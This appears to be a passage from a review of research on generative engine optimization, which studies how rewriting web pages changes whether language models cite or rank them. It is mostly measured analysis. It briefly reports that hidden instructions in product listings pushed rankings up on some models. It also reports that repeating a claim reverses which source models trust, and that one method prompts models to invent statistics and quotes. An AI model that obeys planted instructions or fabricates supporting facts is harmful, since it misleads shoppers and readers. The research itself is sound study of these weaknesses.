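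Wu and colleagues' unedited pages scored 19.4 on position-adjusted word count, almost the same as in 2023. Adding quotations raised this to 23.1, a gain of 19%, less than half the original figure. Adding statistics, the second-best method in 2023, gained only 2%. Improving fluency gained the most, 22%, and an authoritative tone gained 14%, more than it had with GPT-3.5. Keyword stuffing lowered the score by 7%. Fluency also beat quotations on the study's two other sets of queries, one about shopping and one of research questions, and keyword stuffing helped slightly on both.

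In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) got much worse results on GEO-bench queries. They kept Google's top five pages, added a sixth, an advertiser's page written by GPT-4o-mini, and applied the 2023 rewrites to that page. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the page's visibility fell from 8.9% to between 4.6% and 5.6% after the rewrites. It also fell with GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Text from a language model is already fluent, which may have left little to improve. The result suggests that publishers who generate pages with one model and optimize them with another could lose visibility, but it is weak evidence about pages written by people.

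Both teams compared the old methods with their own new rewriting programs, and had no particular reason to make the old methods perform as well as possible. Their figures may still be right, but a replication by researchers without a program to promote would be useful.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested all the methods except keyword stuffing on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, from video games to news, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It measured how much earlier in the answer the model cited the edited page, rather than counting words. None of the eight methods produced a statistically significant improvement in any area with either model. On general web questions with GPT-4o-mini, adding quotations moved the page by 0.00 places on average, and adding statistics moved it about half a place down.

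Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2023 paper to the choice of measure. This is probably part of the explanation, since a model can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. They also argue that the 2023 results agree with theirs, because the position-adjusted scores in that paper show "a general decrease". That is hard to accept, because eight of the nine methods still beat the unedited page on the position-adjusted measure, even though most of those scores are slightly lower than the corresponding plain word counts. The two studies also used different queries, pages and models, any of which could account for some of the difference in results.

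Of these tests, only the one by Kong and colleagues used consumer AI products from 2026. They published six versions of a page for each fictional product on a live website, one with the original text and five rewritten by different methods. They then asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok to open the six pages and rank them. The researchers supplied the web addresses, so this test doesn't show whether the chatbots would find the pages on their own either.

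The version with added statistics came first for 10% of the products on ChatGPT, 11% on Grok and 5% on Gemini. Picking at random would give 17%, but a version written by a newer optimization program took most of the first places. On ChatGPT, the statistics version had an average rank of 3.2 out of six, against 5.3 for the original text. It also had a better average rank than the original on Grok and, by a smaller margin, on Gemini, although Gemini put the original first more often than the statistics version.

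The product names on these pages included the name of the method used for each version, which may have influenced the models' rankings. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral ones and tested ChatGPT again, the statistics version came first for 21% of the products, up from 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions and reviews as plain text, instead ranked the original above the statistics version, with average ranks of 1.9 and 4.7.

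## Which retrieved page a model cites

The 2023 rewrites helped a page in some later tests and hurt it in others, so they don't establish what a model responds to when it has several pages in its context. A common view is that models favour assertive, easily quoted text, and Evan Bailyn's remark that chatbots look for superlatives is one version of it. Experiments support the preference for easily quoted text much better than the preference for assertive text.

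Some of these experiments record which page the model cites first, while others record which of two conflicting answers it gives, or which product or paper it picks from a list. A result for one of these outcomes is only a rough guide to the others.

### When two pages disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran the first careful test in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question, usually a few hundred words. They called the dataset ConflictingQA. The version they used for Llama 2, one of the five models they tested, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

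The researchers gave a model a yes-or-no question and two passages, one supporting each answer, and told it to answer from those passages alone. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and ran each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer it supports. If a passage linking aspartame to cancer is paired with six opposing passages in both orders, and the model answers yes in nine of the 12 trials, the win rate is 75%.

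In four of the five models, passages closer in meaning to the question won more often. GPT-4 was the exception, but its result rests on only 38 passages. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference.

This correlation could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the passages and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Four edits that made a passage more relevant to the question, such as adding a sentence that answered it directly or an opening line identifying the question, raised win rates substantially. The other six, which included adding scientific references and making the tone more objective, technical or confident, had little effect or lowered the win rate.

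Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and ignore signs of credibility that people care about. That is a fair reading of the relevance edits, since a line announcing the topic adds no evidence. The result for references is harder to interpret. The researchers had an early Claude model write the edits and told it to include references to scientific sources without supplying any, so Claude had to come up with them. A model that gives such references no weight isn't obviously at fault.

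Keyword stuffing was among the edits that helped, although it lowered a page's share of the answer in the 2023 GEO experiment. Extra sentences about the question may make clearer which side a passage takes without giving the model anything worth quoting.

Tan and colleagues, cited in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), found that models prefer machine-written passages when passages conflict. The same edits are weak evidence that this preference isn't strong everywhere, because Claude's full rewrites for tone did not beat the original web text.

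When Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing single passages were from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the passages' win rates against other passages. A publisher who asks a chatbot to score a draft may therefore learn little about how the page will do against others.

### When two pages differ in one respect

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) measured citations directly. They work at Sprinklr, a software company, and wanted a checklist for marketing teams. They took 100 product reviews and replaced the brands and publishers with invented names so that fame couldn't affect the outcome. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the page gave a price. A model received both versions as if they were search results and answered a shopper's question with citations.

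Each factor had 80 pairs, and each pair came with three wordings of the question. The researchers ran every combination five times, in both orders except when order was the factor under test. This made 252,000 trials across six models.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means both versions were equally likely to get the first citation. In a typical pair, a ratio of 3 means the favoured version got it three times out of four, and a ratio of 9 means nine times out of ten. Above 10,000, the other version almost never got the first citation, and the exact number means little.

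| Favoured version and alternative | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list, second in the list | 1,795 | Over 10,000 |
| On topic, off topic | 221 | Over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, dated 2019 | 14.4 | Over 10,000 |
| Price given, no price | 6.26 | Over 10,000 |
| Question's key terms present, missing | 5.99 | 40.0 |
| Confident, hedged | 2.67 | 754 |
| Claims with evidence, without | 2.09 | Over 10,000 |
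| Neutral tone, promotional tone | 1.31 | 362 |
| Related facts together, scattered | 1.13 | 3.87 |
| Organised sections, dense paragraphs | 0.78 | 1.68 |

The off-topic version unsurprisingly lost, since it discussed unrelated products. The comparison of key terms is more useful to a publisher because both pages are about the right product. The page that used the question's terms still got the first citation at least 86% of the time in a typical pair. Formatting made little difference, and three of the six models slightly favoured the dense paragraphs.

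Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, price, recency and position "gatekeepers", and write that all four had large effects, with ratios above 100, across all six models. But in their own figures, four models had ratios between 6 and 36 for price, and two had ratios of 14 and 69 for dates. Those effects are still large, but a page without a price could be cited some of the time.

GPT-5 Mini strongly favoured a page dated 2026 over one dated 2019, with a ratio of 1,494. The ratio was only 3.5 for a 2026 page against an undated one, and 1.6 for an undated page against a 2019 one. If each date had a fixed effect on a page's appeal, the first ratio would be the product of the other two, about 5.6. The model therefore seems to use dates mainly when it can compare them. The pages matched in everything else, so putting a new date on an old review would presumably work as well as updating it.

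The evidence result also differs from Wan and colleagues' finding on references. In the product reviews, evidence meant details such as tests and certifications, which bear directly on what a shopper wants to know. A reference added to a passage about aspartame may not help a model answer yes or no. Both results could hold if models respond to evidence mostly when it is part of the answer.

### How much position matters

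The ratios for position are the largest in the table, but they come from pairs of pages that differed only in order. The models nearly always cited the first page in these pairs. This doesn't show that they would still cite the first page if the second were much better.

When the options differ, most models seem to give position less weight. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended the second hotel in a list 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that position explained 6.5% of the variation in how models ranked products, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, excluded one small Llama model from its comparisons between models because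 position drove so many of that model's choices.

These studies measured recommendations, so their results may not hold for citations. Puerto and colleagues measured citations and found that moving a page earlier in the context did more to get it cited than most rewrites did. Position probably matters a good deal when pages are similar, as pages about popular products often are.

### Who published the page

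Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, and Vishwakarma and colleagues disguised the publishers. Real search results include both, and a familiar name can change which page a model cites even when the text stays the same.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models choose between versions of the same news story or research paper under different publishers' names. The effect of a name depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. That seems sensible, because a medical journal's name is much better evidence about a medical paper than about a computer vision one. The names also affected choices between real articles that differed in content. Swapping the outlets' labels on news coverage of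 3,855 events shifted the models' choices, and an instruction not to favour any source did little to prevent this.

Newer models show the same tendency when they do the searching. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers and select results. They first identified which websites each model favoured or avoided among results that met the same requirements. They then paired results from favoured sites with results from avoided sites and swapped the site names without changing the text.

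A favoured name raised an item's chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers, and 2.5 to 24 points for hotels. The gain in shopping was 27 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the more recent models.

A model could also choose a worse result from a favoured site. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases in which the model selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the model chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the worse item came from the avoided site and the better one from the favoured site, it did so 2% of the time. Unlike the name swap, this comparison used different items, so part of the gap may come from differences that the list of requirements missed.

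*Incumbent Advantage* seems to contradict this, because a product's brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings. A brand isn't the same as a website, but the studies' designs probably explain more of the difference. The products in *Incumbent Advantage* ranged from clearly good to clearly bad, so quality could largely decide the ranking. Brand had its largest effect among products of middling quality, where the specifications didn't decide it. Song and colleagues swapped names only in pairs that met the same requirements, so a name had more influence.

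A shop's name also has more influence when information is missing. Song and colleagues saw models justify choosing a favoured shop by assuming its prices were low, even though the result gave no price. Adding the same suitable price to both products cut the favoured shop's selection rate by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. A little-known seller may therefore gain more from stating a price than a famous one. Some of these preferences may come from training, since the researchers made models favour an invented shop by training them on examples where its products were usually better.

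A source's name also affects which source a model follows when sources disagree about a fact. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models two tables about a fictional person, place or product, with one detail in conflict, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored tables with any named source over tables with none.

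Repetition reversed that order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government table once, the models switched to the social media version. The probability they gave to each answer shifted by about 30 points on average. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was just 6 points. The models responded mostly to the repeated text, and very little to the number of people who supposedly agreed.

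That is a problem if an engine retrieves several copies of a claim, such as First Page Sage's hot-tub statements. The experiment used short tables and multiple-choice questions, so commercial engines may handle duplicates better. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped somewhat, but usually didn't restore the original order.

### Citable text and assertive text

Confident wording beat hedged wording in all six models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested. In the Kimi and GPT models, the confident version got between 73% and 91% of first citations in a typical pair. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it got nearly all of them. But Wan and colleagues found that rewriting a passage more confidently had no effect or hurt it. Tests of an authoritative tone after the 2023 paper also had conflicting results, and Martinez rates the support for it as "weak and unstable".

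The wording of the edits probably explains much of this. Wan and colleagues made ordinary web prose more confident. Vishwakarma and colleagues compared confident product copy with a heavily hedged version, in which an invented cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction". A careful reviewer wouldn't write that about a specification, and the qualifiers make the figure much harder to quote. So heavy hedging seems to hurt a page, while making ordinary prose more confident seems to help little.

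Promotional language doesn't seem to help either. All six models tended to cite the neutral version over the promotional one, although the difference was statistically significant in only two or three of them. This is evidence against Bailyn's theory of superlatives, at least for which page is cited first.

"Assertive" and "citable" describe different properties. Assertive text expresses no doubt. Citable text contains a passage that answers the question and makes sense without the rest of the page. Suppose a reader asks whether vinegar kills dandelions, and the gardener's page has this invented paragraph:

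Last June we tried household vinegar on 40 dandelions by the fence. The leaves were brown by the next morning, and we thought the job was done. July was very wet, which may have made a difference. When we went back in August, we counted 29 that seemed to have recovered.

Here is the same finding in a more citable form:

> Vinegar probably doesn't kill dandelions for good. We sprayed 40 plants with household vinegar last June, and 29 had regrown by August, although a very wet July may have helped them.

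The second version gives the whole finding in its second sentence, right after the reader's question. It is no more assertive than the first, since it still has a "probably" and a "may" and keeps the warning about the weather. In the first version, "We counted 29" means nothing on its own, and the easiest sentence to quote is the one about brown leaves, which would suggest that vinegar works. Text can also be assertive without being citable. For example, "The results were unmistakable, and we will never use it again" doesn't identify what "it" was.

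The experiments partly support this distinction. In Wan and colleagues' test, adding one sentence that stated the answer helped, while making the whole passage more confident did not. But the added sentence was blunt, so the test doesn't show how well a direct but cautious one would work. Vishwakarma and colleagues found a large advantage for using the question's terms and a much smaller one for keeping related facts together. Their models had the full text of both pages, so they could collect scattered facts. An engine that passes on only part of a page might include the brown leaves but omit the 29 survivors.

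Hedged or poorly supported text can still determine a model's answer when no other text competes with it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions along with explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. The model's accuracy rose from 67% to 85%, about the same as with sound explanations. Its stated confidence stayed at about 84%, while sound explanations raised it to 94%. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern.

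None of these experiments compares a cautious, self-contained sentence with an equally self-contained boast, so they don't show how the gardener's page would fare against one from a company selling vinegar spray. The boast may well have some advantage. But the gardener can avoid a further disadvantage, without claiming more than the test showed, by putting the doubt in the same sentence as the count. A model that copies the sentence will then include the wet July, though one that paraphrases it could still leave the weather out.

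## Programs that learn how to rewrite pages

A publisher can't easily tell in advance whether following a fixed rule, such as adding quotations, will help or hurt a page. Since 2025, researchers have built programs that find out by trial and error. Each program edits a page, gives it to a language model along with competing pages, and keeps the edit if it made the page more visible in the model's answer.

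*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* writes the goal as a formula:

d* = the d′ that maximises E[V(q, d′, G)], subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ τ

Here d is the original page, d′ is a rewrite and q is a reader's question. V is 1 if the engine G cites the rewrite and 0 if it doesn't. E averages V over the questions people might ask. Sim measures how similar the rewrite is to the original, and τ is the lowest similarity allowed. Other programs replace V with a page's share of the answer or a product's place in a list.

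Without the similarity limit, the most citable version of the gardener's page might include a made-up trial of 5,000 dandelions. Averaging over questions matters because the gardener doesn't know which ones readers will ask. A program trained on a single question may learn only to repeat that question's wording, so a fair test needs questions that weren't in the training set.

### Learning an engine's preferences

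AutoGEO, the program that Wu and colleagues built, first works out what an engine seems to like. It collects the engine's answers to thousands of questions, each with five candidate pages, and picks out the pages with the highest and lowest visibility in each answer. Gemini models then turn these pairs into rules in four steps:

1. Explain why the engine probably made more use of the winning page.
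2. Reduce each explanation to short, general rules.
3. Merge the rules in batches, then merge the results until one list remains.
4. Remove anything that refers to a particular question.

This produced 15 rules for a Gemini engine answering research questions. They include putting the conclusion first, explaining causes, keeping a neutral tone and covering the whole topic, which is mostly ordinary writing advice. Some of this advice may come from the researchers, since the prompt for the first step suggests factors to consider, such as directness and structure. But the rules seem to work, because each raised visibility when Wu and colleagues tried it alone.

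The rule lists for Gemini, GPT and Claude engines overlapped by 79–84%. The lists differed more by subject than by engine. Rules for shopping questions overlapped with those for the other two subjects by only 35–40%, and emphasized pros and cons, model numbers and step-by-step guidance more.

AutoGEO uses the rules in two ways. The prompted version gives them to a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asks it to rewrite the page. The trained version teaches a much smaller model to do the same job for less than 1% of the running cost. The small model first imitates 4,976 successful rewrites by the large one. It then writes eight versions of each page and receives a reward based on the page's visibility in the engine's answer, the share of rules it followed, and how well it kept the original's key points.

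Removing the reward for following rules lowered the trained version's visibility from 38.5% to 31.4%, while removing the reward for visibility itself lowered it only to 34.4%. Visibility measured from a single answer is noisy, so the rules may have given the small model a steadier signal.

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 35.99%. It comes from these position-adjusted word counts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the engine:

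| Questions | Unedited page | Fluency recipe | AutoGEO, prompted | AutoGEO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEO-bench | 19.4 | 23.7 | 34.9 | 27.1 |
| Research | 20.2 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 38.5 |
| Shopping | 18.3 | 23.0 | 34.1 | 25.3 |

Across the three sets, the prompted version beat the fluency recipe by an average of 51% and the trained version by 21%. The 35.99% figure is the average of these two, so it compares AutoGEO with the best of the 2023 recipes, not with an unedited page. Against unedited pages, the average gains were 94% for the prompted version and 56% for the trained one. Like the 2023 figures, these are conditional effects on a page's share of an answer.

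The gains were smaller on some other engines. With Claude 3 Haiku, the prompted version raised visibility on GEO-bench from 19.3% to 22.3%. Wu and colleagues say that AutoGEO maintains the quality of the engine's answers, and most of their scores support this. But on research questions with Claude, citation precision fell from 97% to 85%.

### Optimizing product listings

A shopping assistant often returns a ranked list, so a rewrite can be scored by the number of places the product moves. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 requests for recommendations from a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of these requests, five language models ranked the ten products. A rewriting model then edited one listing without seeing the request, and the five models ranked the products again.

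Bagga and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rewrite product descriptions using 15 common rewriting strategies. Eleven did worse than a one-sentence request to optimize the description so that a language model would rank it higher. An authoritative tone lowered a product's ranking by up to 1.4 places, and an advertising style lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3. The ranking models had instructions to mark down listings that looked manipulative, which may have made the advertising style do worse than it would elsewhere.

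The researchers then had GPT-4.1 improve the prompts. After each batch of listings, it read the scores that every earlier prompt had received with four ranking models and wrote a new prompt. At the end, the program kept the prompt that had done best on a separate set of requests.

The 15 prompts became much alike after optimization, although they started out very different. A typical optimized prompt has the model write a short summary of the product, then labelled sections with bullet points, common uses and answers to questions buyers might ask. The model must also include words and synonyms that people might search for, without stuffing them in, and keep to the facts.

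Optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations of recipe and ranking model, but much of that improvement was recovery from bad starting points. The best optimized prompt moved a product up by an average of only 0.29 places across the five ranking models. The one-sentence request moved it up by 0.56 places when GPT-5 did the rewriting and by 0.57 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A seller in this test would have gained more by using a stronger rewriting model than by searching for a better prompt for GPT-4.1. Bagga and colleagues didn't optimize prompts for the stronger rewriters, so the two approaches might work well together.

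The researchers also tested whether an optimizer would learn to manipulate rankings. With GPT-5 as the ranking model, listings full of superlatives dropped 4.1 places, and GPT-5 flagged them all as questionable. When the optimizer had to improve the ranking without being detected, it shifted toward neutral, factual prose, and the listings gained half a place. The researchers conclude that the gains come from better content, not manipulation. The results for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini fit that conclusion fairly well, but hidden instructions still raised products by 2.5 places with DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.4 places with Llama 4 Maverick.

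### Choosing features before writing

AutoGEO and E-GEO start from existing text, while FeatGEO, by Liu and Xu, starts with settings for 13 features of a page, including its length, how many statistics and quotations it contains, and how assertive it sounds. A language model then writes a complete page to match those settings.

The program finds the settings by a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with eight combinations taken from pages that the engine already cites, and has a model write a page for each. It scores the pages for visibility and quality, drops combinations that others beat on both, and makes random changes to the rest. After eight rounds, it has a set of pages that balance visibility and quality in different ways.

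Liu and Xu report results for the most visible page from each set. Its position-adjusted word count was 18.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the engine, compared with 13.3% for the starting page. The figure rose from 8.9% to 15.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.2% to 10.2% with Qwen-plus.

Like the 2023 recipes, AutoGEO lowered the visibility of the same model-written starting pages with all three engines. On pages written by people, AutoGEO raised visibility from 18.7% to 22.9%, and eight of the nine recipes raised it by less. This supports the idea that rewriting does little for text that is already fluent. A program's reported gain therefore depends heavily on the pages it starts from.

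The paper's evidence on which feature settings make a page visible is mixed. In an example about education, one page had 23.7% visibility and a quality score of 87.8, while another had 8.4% and 92.7. According to the paper, the more visible page relied more on statistics and references, but the paper's table gives that page lower settings for both. That page did have more quotations and a more assertive tone. In a separate test that turned features down one at a time, statistics and references contributed most.

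The quality scores also depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the pages and then rated the answers that used them, and its ratings put FeatGEO almost four points ahead of the best recipe. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the lead was half a point. The visibility scores don't depend on a judge, since a program calculates them from the citations.

This kind of search requires many model calls. Testing eight combinations in each of eight rounds, with five evaluations per combination, takes 320 evaluations for one topic, and each evaluation needs one call to write an answer and another to judge it. That may be reasonable for a product launch, but probably not for every page on a gardening site.

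### Diagnosing an uncited page

All these programs look for changes that raise a score, whether or not those changes fix what was wrong with the page. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* first identifies why pages weren't cited. It compared 949 uncited pages with pages that the engine had cited for the same questions, and used a language model to classify what went wrong. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 84% of a sample of 100.

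| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The engine can't extract usable text | 23.6% | The answer is inside an interactive widget |
| The page doesn't contain what the question needs | 65.5% | A page on UK tax dates for a question about US ones |
| The answer is there but badly presented | 5.4% | Three pages of background come before one useful sentence |
| The cause lies outside the page | 5.5% | The engine prefers Wikipedia for the same facts |

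The table counts each page only under the first problem it has, so some pages in the top two rows may also be badly presented. Even so, most of the uncited pages needed different information, which suggests that changing tone and fluency addresses only a small part of the problem.

The study's program, AgentGEO, compares an uncited page with its highest-ranked cited competitor to diagnose why it wasn't cited. It then picks a repair that suits the diagnosis and asks the engine the question again. If the repair fails, the program records the failure and tries another. It does this for 20 practice questions, then combines the successful repairs, changing only the affected parts of the page.

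On 40 new questions per page, AgentGEO raised the citation rate from 56.6% to 79.5%, while AutoGEO reached 68.8%. The simple recipe of making the page easier to understand reached 71.1%, although the paper calls AutoGEO the strongest alternative. AutoGEO also lowered the citation rate in five of ten subject areas. AgentGEO's lead was largest on pages with messy code, where it raised the rate from 38% to 67% and AutoGEO reached 46%.

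These tests guaranteed the page a place in the context. The researchers also ran a smaller search engine in which the page had to compete with 50 others for ten places. The repairs raised its chance of reaching the model from 51.7% to 67.4%, and its chance of being cited once there from 85.2% to 89.4%. The overall citation rate rose from 43.6% to 59.8%, mostly through better retrieval. This test gives better evidence than one with a fixed set of pages, but its search engine used BM25, a formula that ranks pages by matching words. The test questions also came from keywords in each page's own title, which probably made matching easier than it would be on the web.

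In a test with ChatGPT's web search, the citation rate rose from 39% to 48%. The researchers told ChatGPT which pages to open. The test used only 160 questions, so some of the increase could be due to chance.

Some pages stayed uncited whatever the program did. AgentGEO expanded a university's machine learning course page for the question "best online machine learning courses", but the engine still cited Coursera instead. The researchers attributed this to Coursera's reputation, though a site that lists many courses may answer that question better than a page about one course.

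*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* describes QI-GEO, a program that finds information missing from a page without asking an engine any practice questions. QI-GEO links the things a page mentions to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, and adds closely related facts that the page leaves out. The paper reports gains of up to 15.9% on objective measures of visibility and 17.6% on model-judged ones, again with a fixed set of pages.

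### Whether the facts survive

If most uncited pages lack information, a program that repairs them needs a source for that information. AutoGEO's rules require the rewriting model to attribute claims to credible sources and support them with specific data, but the model's prompt contains only the page and the rules. If the page has no data, the model must either ignore the rule or supply its own data.

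AutoGEO's training includes a check on meaning, which rewards rewrites that keep the original's key points and don't contradict them. Suppose a rewrite of the gardener's page adds that "university trials found hand-pulling 90% effective" when no such trials exist. This check would miss the invention because the new claim neither removes nor contradicts any of the gardener's points.

The citation-repair study measures drift by comparing the words in the two versions of a page. By that measure, AgentGEO changed about 5% of a page and AutoGEO changed 25% or more. Smaller edits give a model fewer chances to introduce errors and are much easier for an owner to review. But changing "45 had not regrown" to "55 had not regrown" would barely affect the score. The 2023 recipe for adding statistics scored 95.5% similarity, above AgentGEO's 94.2%, yet it produced unsupported numbers in all 80 of Kong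 and colleagues' product descriptions. AgentGEO also doesn't enforce the minimum similarity in the formula, and relies on keeping its edits local.

FeatGEO has no original facts to preserve because its model makes up the product it advertises. Liu and Xu prompt the model for impressive statistics and authentic-sounding quotes about the brand, and they acknowledge that the pages may contain hallucinations. Their quality score includes credibility, but a model can rate an invented testimonial as highly credible.

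Only Bagga and colleagues had people compare rewrites with the originals. Three volunteers scored 100 rewritten listings on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 100 (completely faithful). The average was 91.1, and no score fell below 77. All the rewrites came from the same one of the 15 optimized prompts, and the scores don't show how many contained a false claim. In the lowest-scoring ones, the model had mostly added praise, such as calling a pair of flip-flops comfortable and stylish.

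Additions like these can still matter to a buyer. One of the paper's sample rewrites, from a different prompt, is for shoe insoles. The original description mentions shock absorption and cushioning on hard surfaces. The optimized version says the insoles reduce the impact on "feet, knees, and lower back", although the original, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention knees or backs.

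## Why a better-cited page can still lose: retrieval and competition

Most tests of rewriting always include the rewritten page in the model's context and leave the competing pages unchanged. On the open web, an engine may not retrieve the page at all, and new wording can make it harder to find. Competitors can also optimize their own pages.

A rewrite's total effect can therefore be worse than its conditional effect. In the gardener's invented figures, a 40% gain in citation after retrieval still left the overall citation rate slightly lower, at 1.32% instead of 1.35%, because retrieval fell from 10% to 7%. As long as the engine searches equally often, the citation rate changes by this factor:

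(new retrieval ÷ old retrieval) × (new citation ÷ old citation)

A 29% drop in retrieval cancels a 40% gain in citation (1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 29%), and a 9% drop cancels a 10% gain.

### A test in which the page can drop out

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a search engine that could measure both effects. They took 2,700 queries from nine datasets, on subjects from medicine to shopping, ran them through Google and kept 171,003 of the pages it found. They also kept each page's title, headings, structured data and meta description (the summary a site writes for search results), which most GEO benchmarks throw away.

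For each query, BM25, the word-matching formula, picks 100 passages from these pages. A language model then reranks them by how well they fit the query, and the top ten go to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer. The researchers randomly chose one page from the top ten and had a model rewrite it without seeing the query. They put the new version into the collection and ran the search again.

They tried eight of the 2023 methods, a combination of all eight, and AutoGEO, which follows rules learned from pages that engines have favoured. These are the results when the methods changed only the body text:

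| Stage | Unedited page | Average of ten methods | AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 at retrieval | 58% | 53% | 37% |
| In the top 10 after reranking | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 39% |

On average, the rewrites cut top-20 presence by about 9%, top-10 presence by 16% and citations by 6%. None of the ten methods raised the citation rate.

Citations fell by less than top-10 presence, so the pages that stayed in the top ten were cited at a higher rate than before. Dividing the citation rate by the share of pages still in the top ten gives a conditional citation rate of about 56% for the average method and 67% for AutoGEO, up from 50%. Part of that rise may be due to selection, since the pages that stayed were probably the most relevant. But the rise shows how AutoGEO can look excellent in a fixed context and still reduce its users' citations by more than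 a fifth.

Much of the damage at retrieval came from vocabulary. One rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", a phrase few people search for. Adding technical terms cut top-20 presence by 14%. An agency that changed the gardener's "weeds" to "invasive broadleaf species" might do similar harm. AutoGEO made pages much longer, which diluted the words that matched the query.

The reranker also ranked pages lower when a rewrite went beyond the question or moved the answer to a later paragraph. Even a small drop can put a page below the cutoff, in which case the model never receives it. In 5.8% of cases, the chosen page fell from tenth place to eleventh.

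The test is biased against rewriting because the researchers chose only pages that already ranked in the top ten. A rewrite could keep a page there or push it out, but the test had no way to count a rewrite that lifted a page from thirtieth place to eighth.

The retrieval loss also depends heavily on BM25. When the researchers switched to a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, top-20 presence fell by an average of only 2%, and AutoGEO's loss shrank from 36% to 2%. With the two retrievers combined, the average loss was 5%. This suggests that most of the retrieval loss came from word matching, though Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that their finding is robust. The later losses were more persistent. With a different reranker, the fall in top-10 presence grew to 19%, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, citations fell by 12%.

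### Edits that help a page get found

Applying the same ten methods only to titles, descriptions, headings and structured data raised average top-20 presence from 58% to 71% and citations slightly, to 52%. Changing the body text as well brought citations back down to 48%. GPT-5-mini took most of its quotations from the body text, so the other fields seem to help mainly by getting a page found.

Kim and colleagues then designed a method that treats the stages separately. It puts important names and numbers in the title and description, opens the body with the main claim, and keeps the wording consistent across paragraphs. It leaves text that is already clear unchanged. This raised citations to 58%, the best result in the study. But they developed the method after seeing what worked on this engine, so it needs a test on another one.

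AgentGEO's repairs, which mostly added missing information, also worked largely through retrieval. So an edit's total effect can be larger than its conditional effect if it adds what people are searching for. The gardener would probably gain more from putting "weeds" and "without chemicals" in the page's title than from any change of tone.

Even a successful rewrite may work for only some versions of a question. The rewritten pages became less visible when the researchers reworded the queries, and the drop was largest when they made the queries more general. This could matter a good deal on commercial engines, which write their own queries and seldom repeat them.

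### Position against wording

Puerto and colleagues left retrieval out of *C-SEO Bench*, but they compared rewriting a page with moving it up in the model's context. Besides the 2023 methods, they tested one that combined several edits and another that put a summary for language models at the top of the page, an idea borrowed from llms.txt.

Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini. (The paper gives the total as 54, but its results cover ten methods in six areas, which would make 60.) The summary helped with retail products and video games, and the combined edit helped with retail products. No method helped significantly with question answering, and none worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

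In retail, the summary raised products by an average of 0.36 places, the largest gain of the three. 26% of the products moved up, 13% moved down and the rest stayed in place. Moving an unedited product to the front of the context raised it by 2.77 places. On general web questions, moving to the front gained 0.87 places, while no rewrite gained more than 0.10.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they placed the pages by hand and first place is the best SEO could achieve. On general web questions, pages they put third did slightly worse on average than in their original positions. A publisher who pays to move from fifth place to third may therefore gain very little.

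### When every page is optimized

Suppose five equally good pages compete for an answer, and the engine divides the answer's words among them in proportion to their appeal. Suppose also that rewriting a page multiplies its appeal by 1.5. If m pages are rewritten, each of them gets 1.5 ÷ (5 + 0.5m) of the answer, and each of the other pages gets 1 ÷ (5 + 0.5m).

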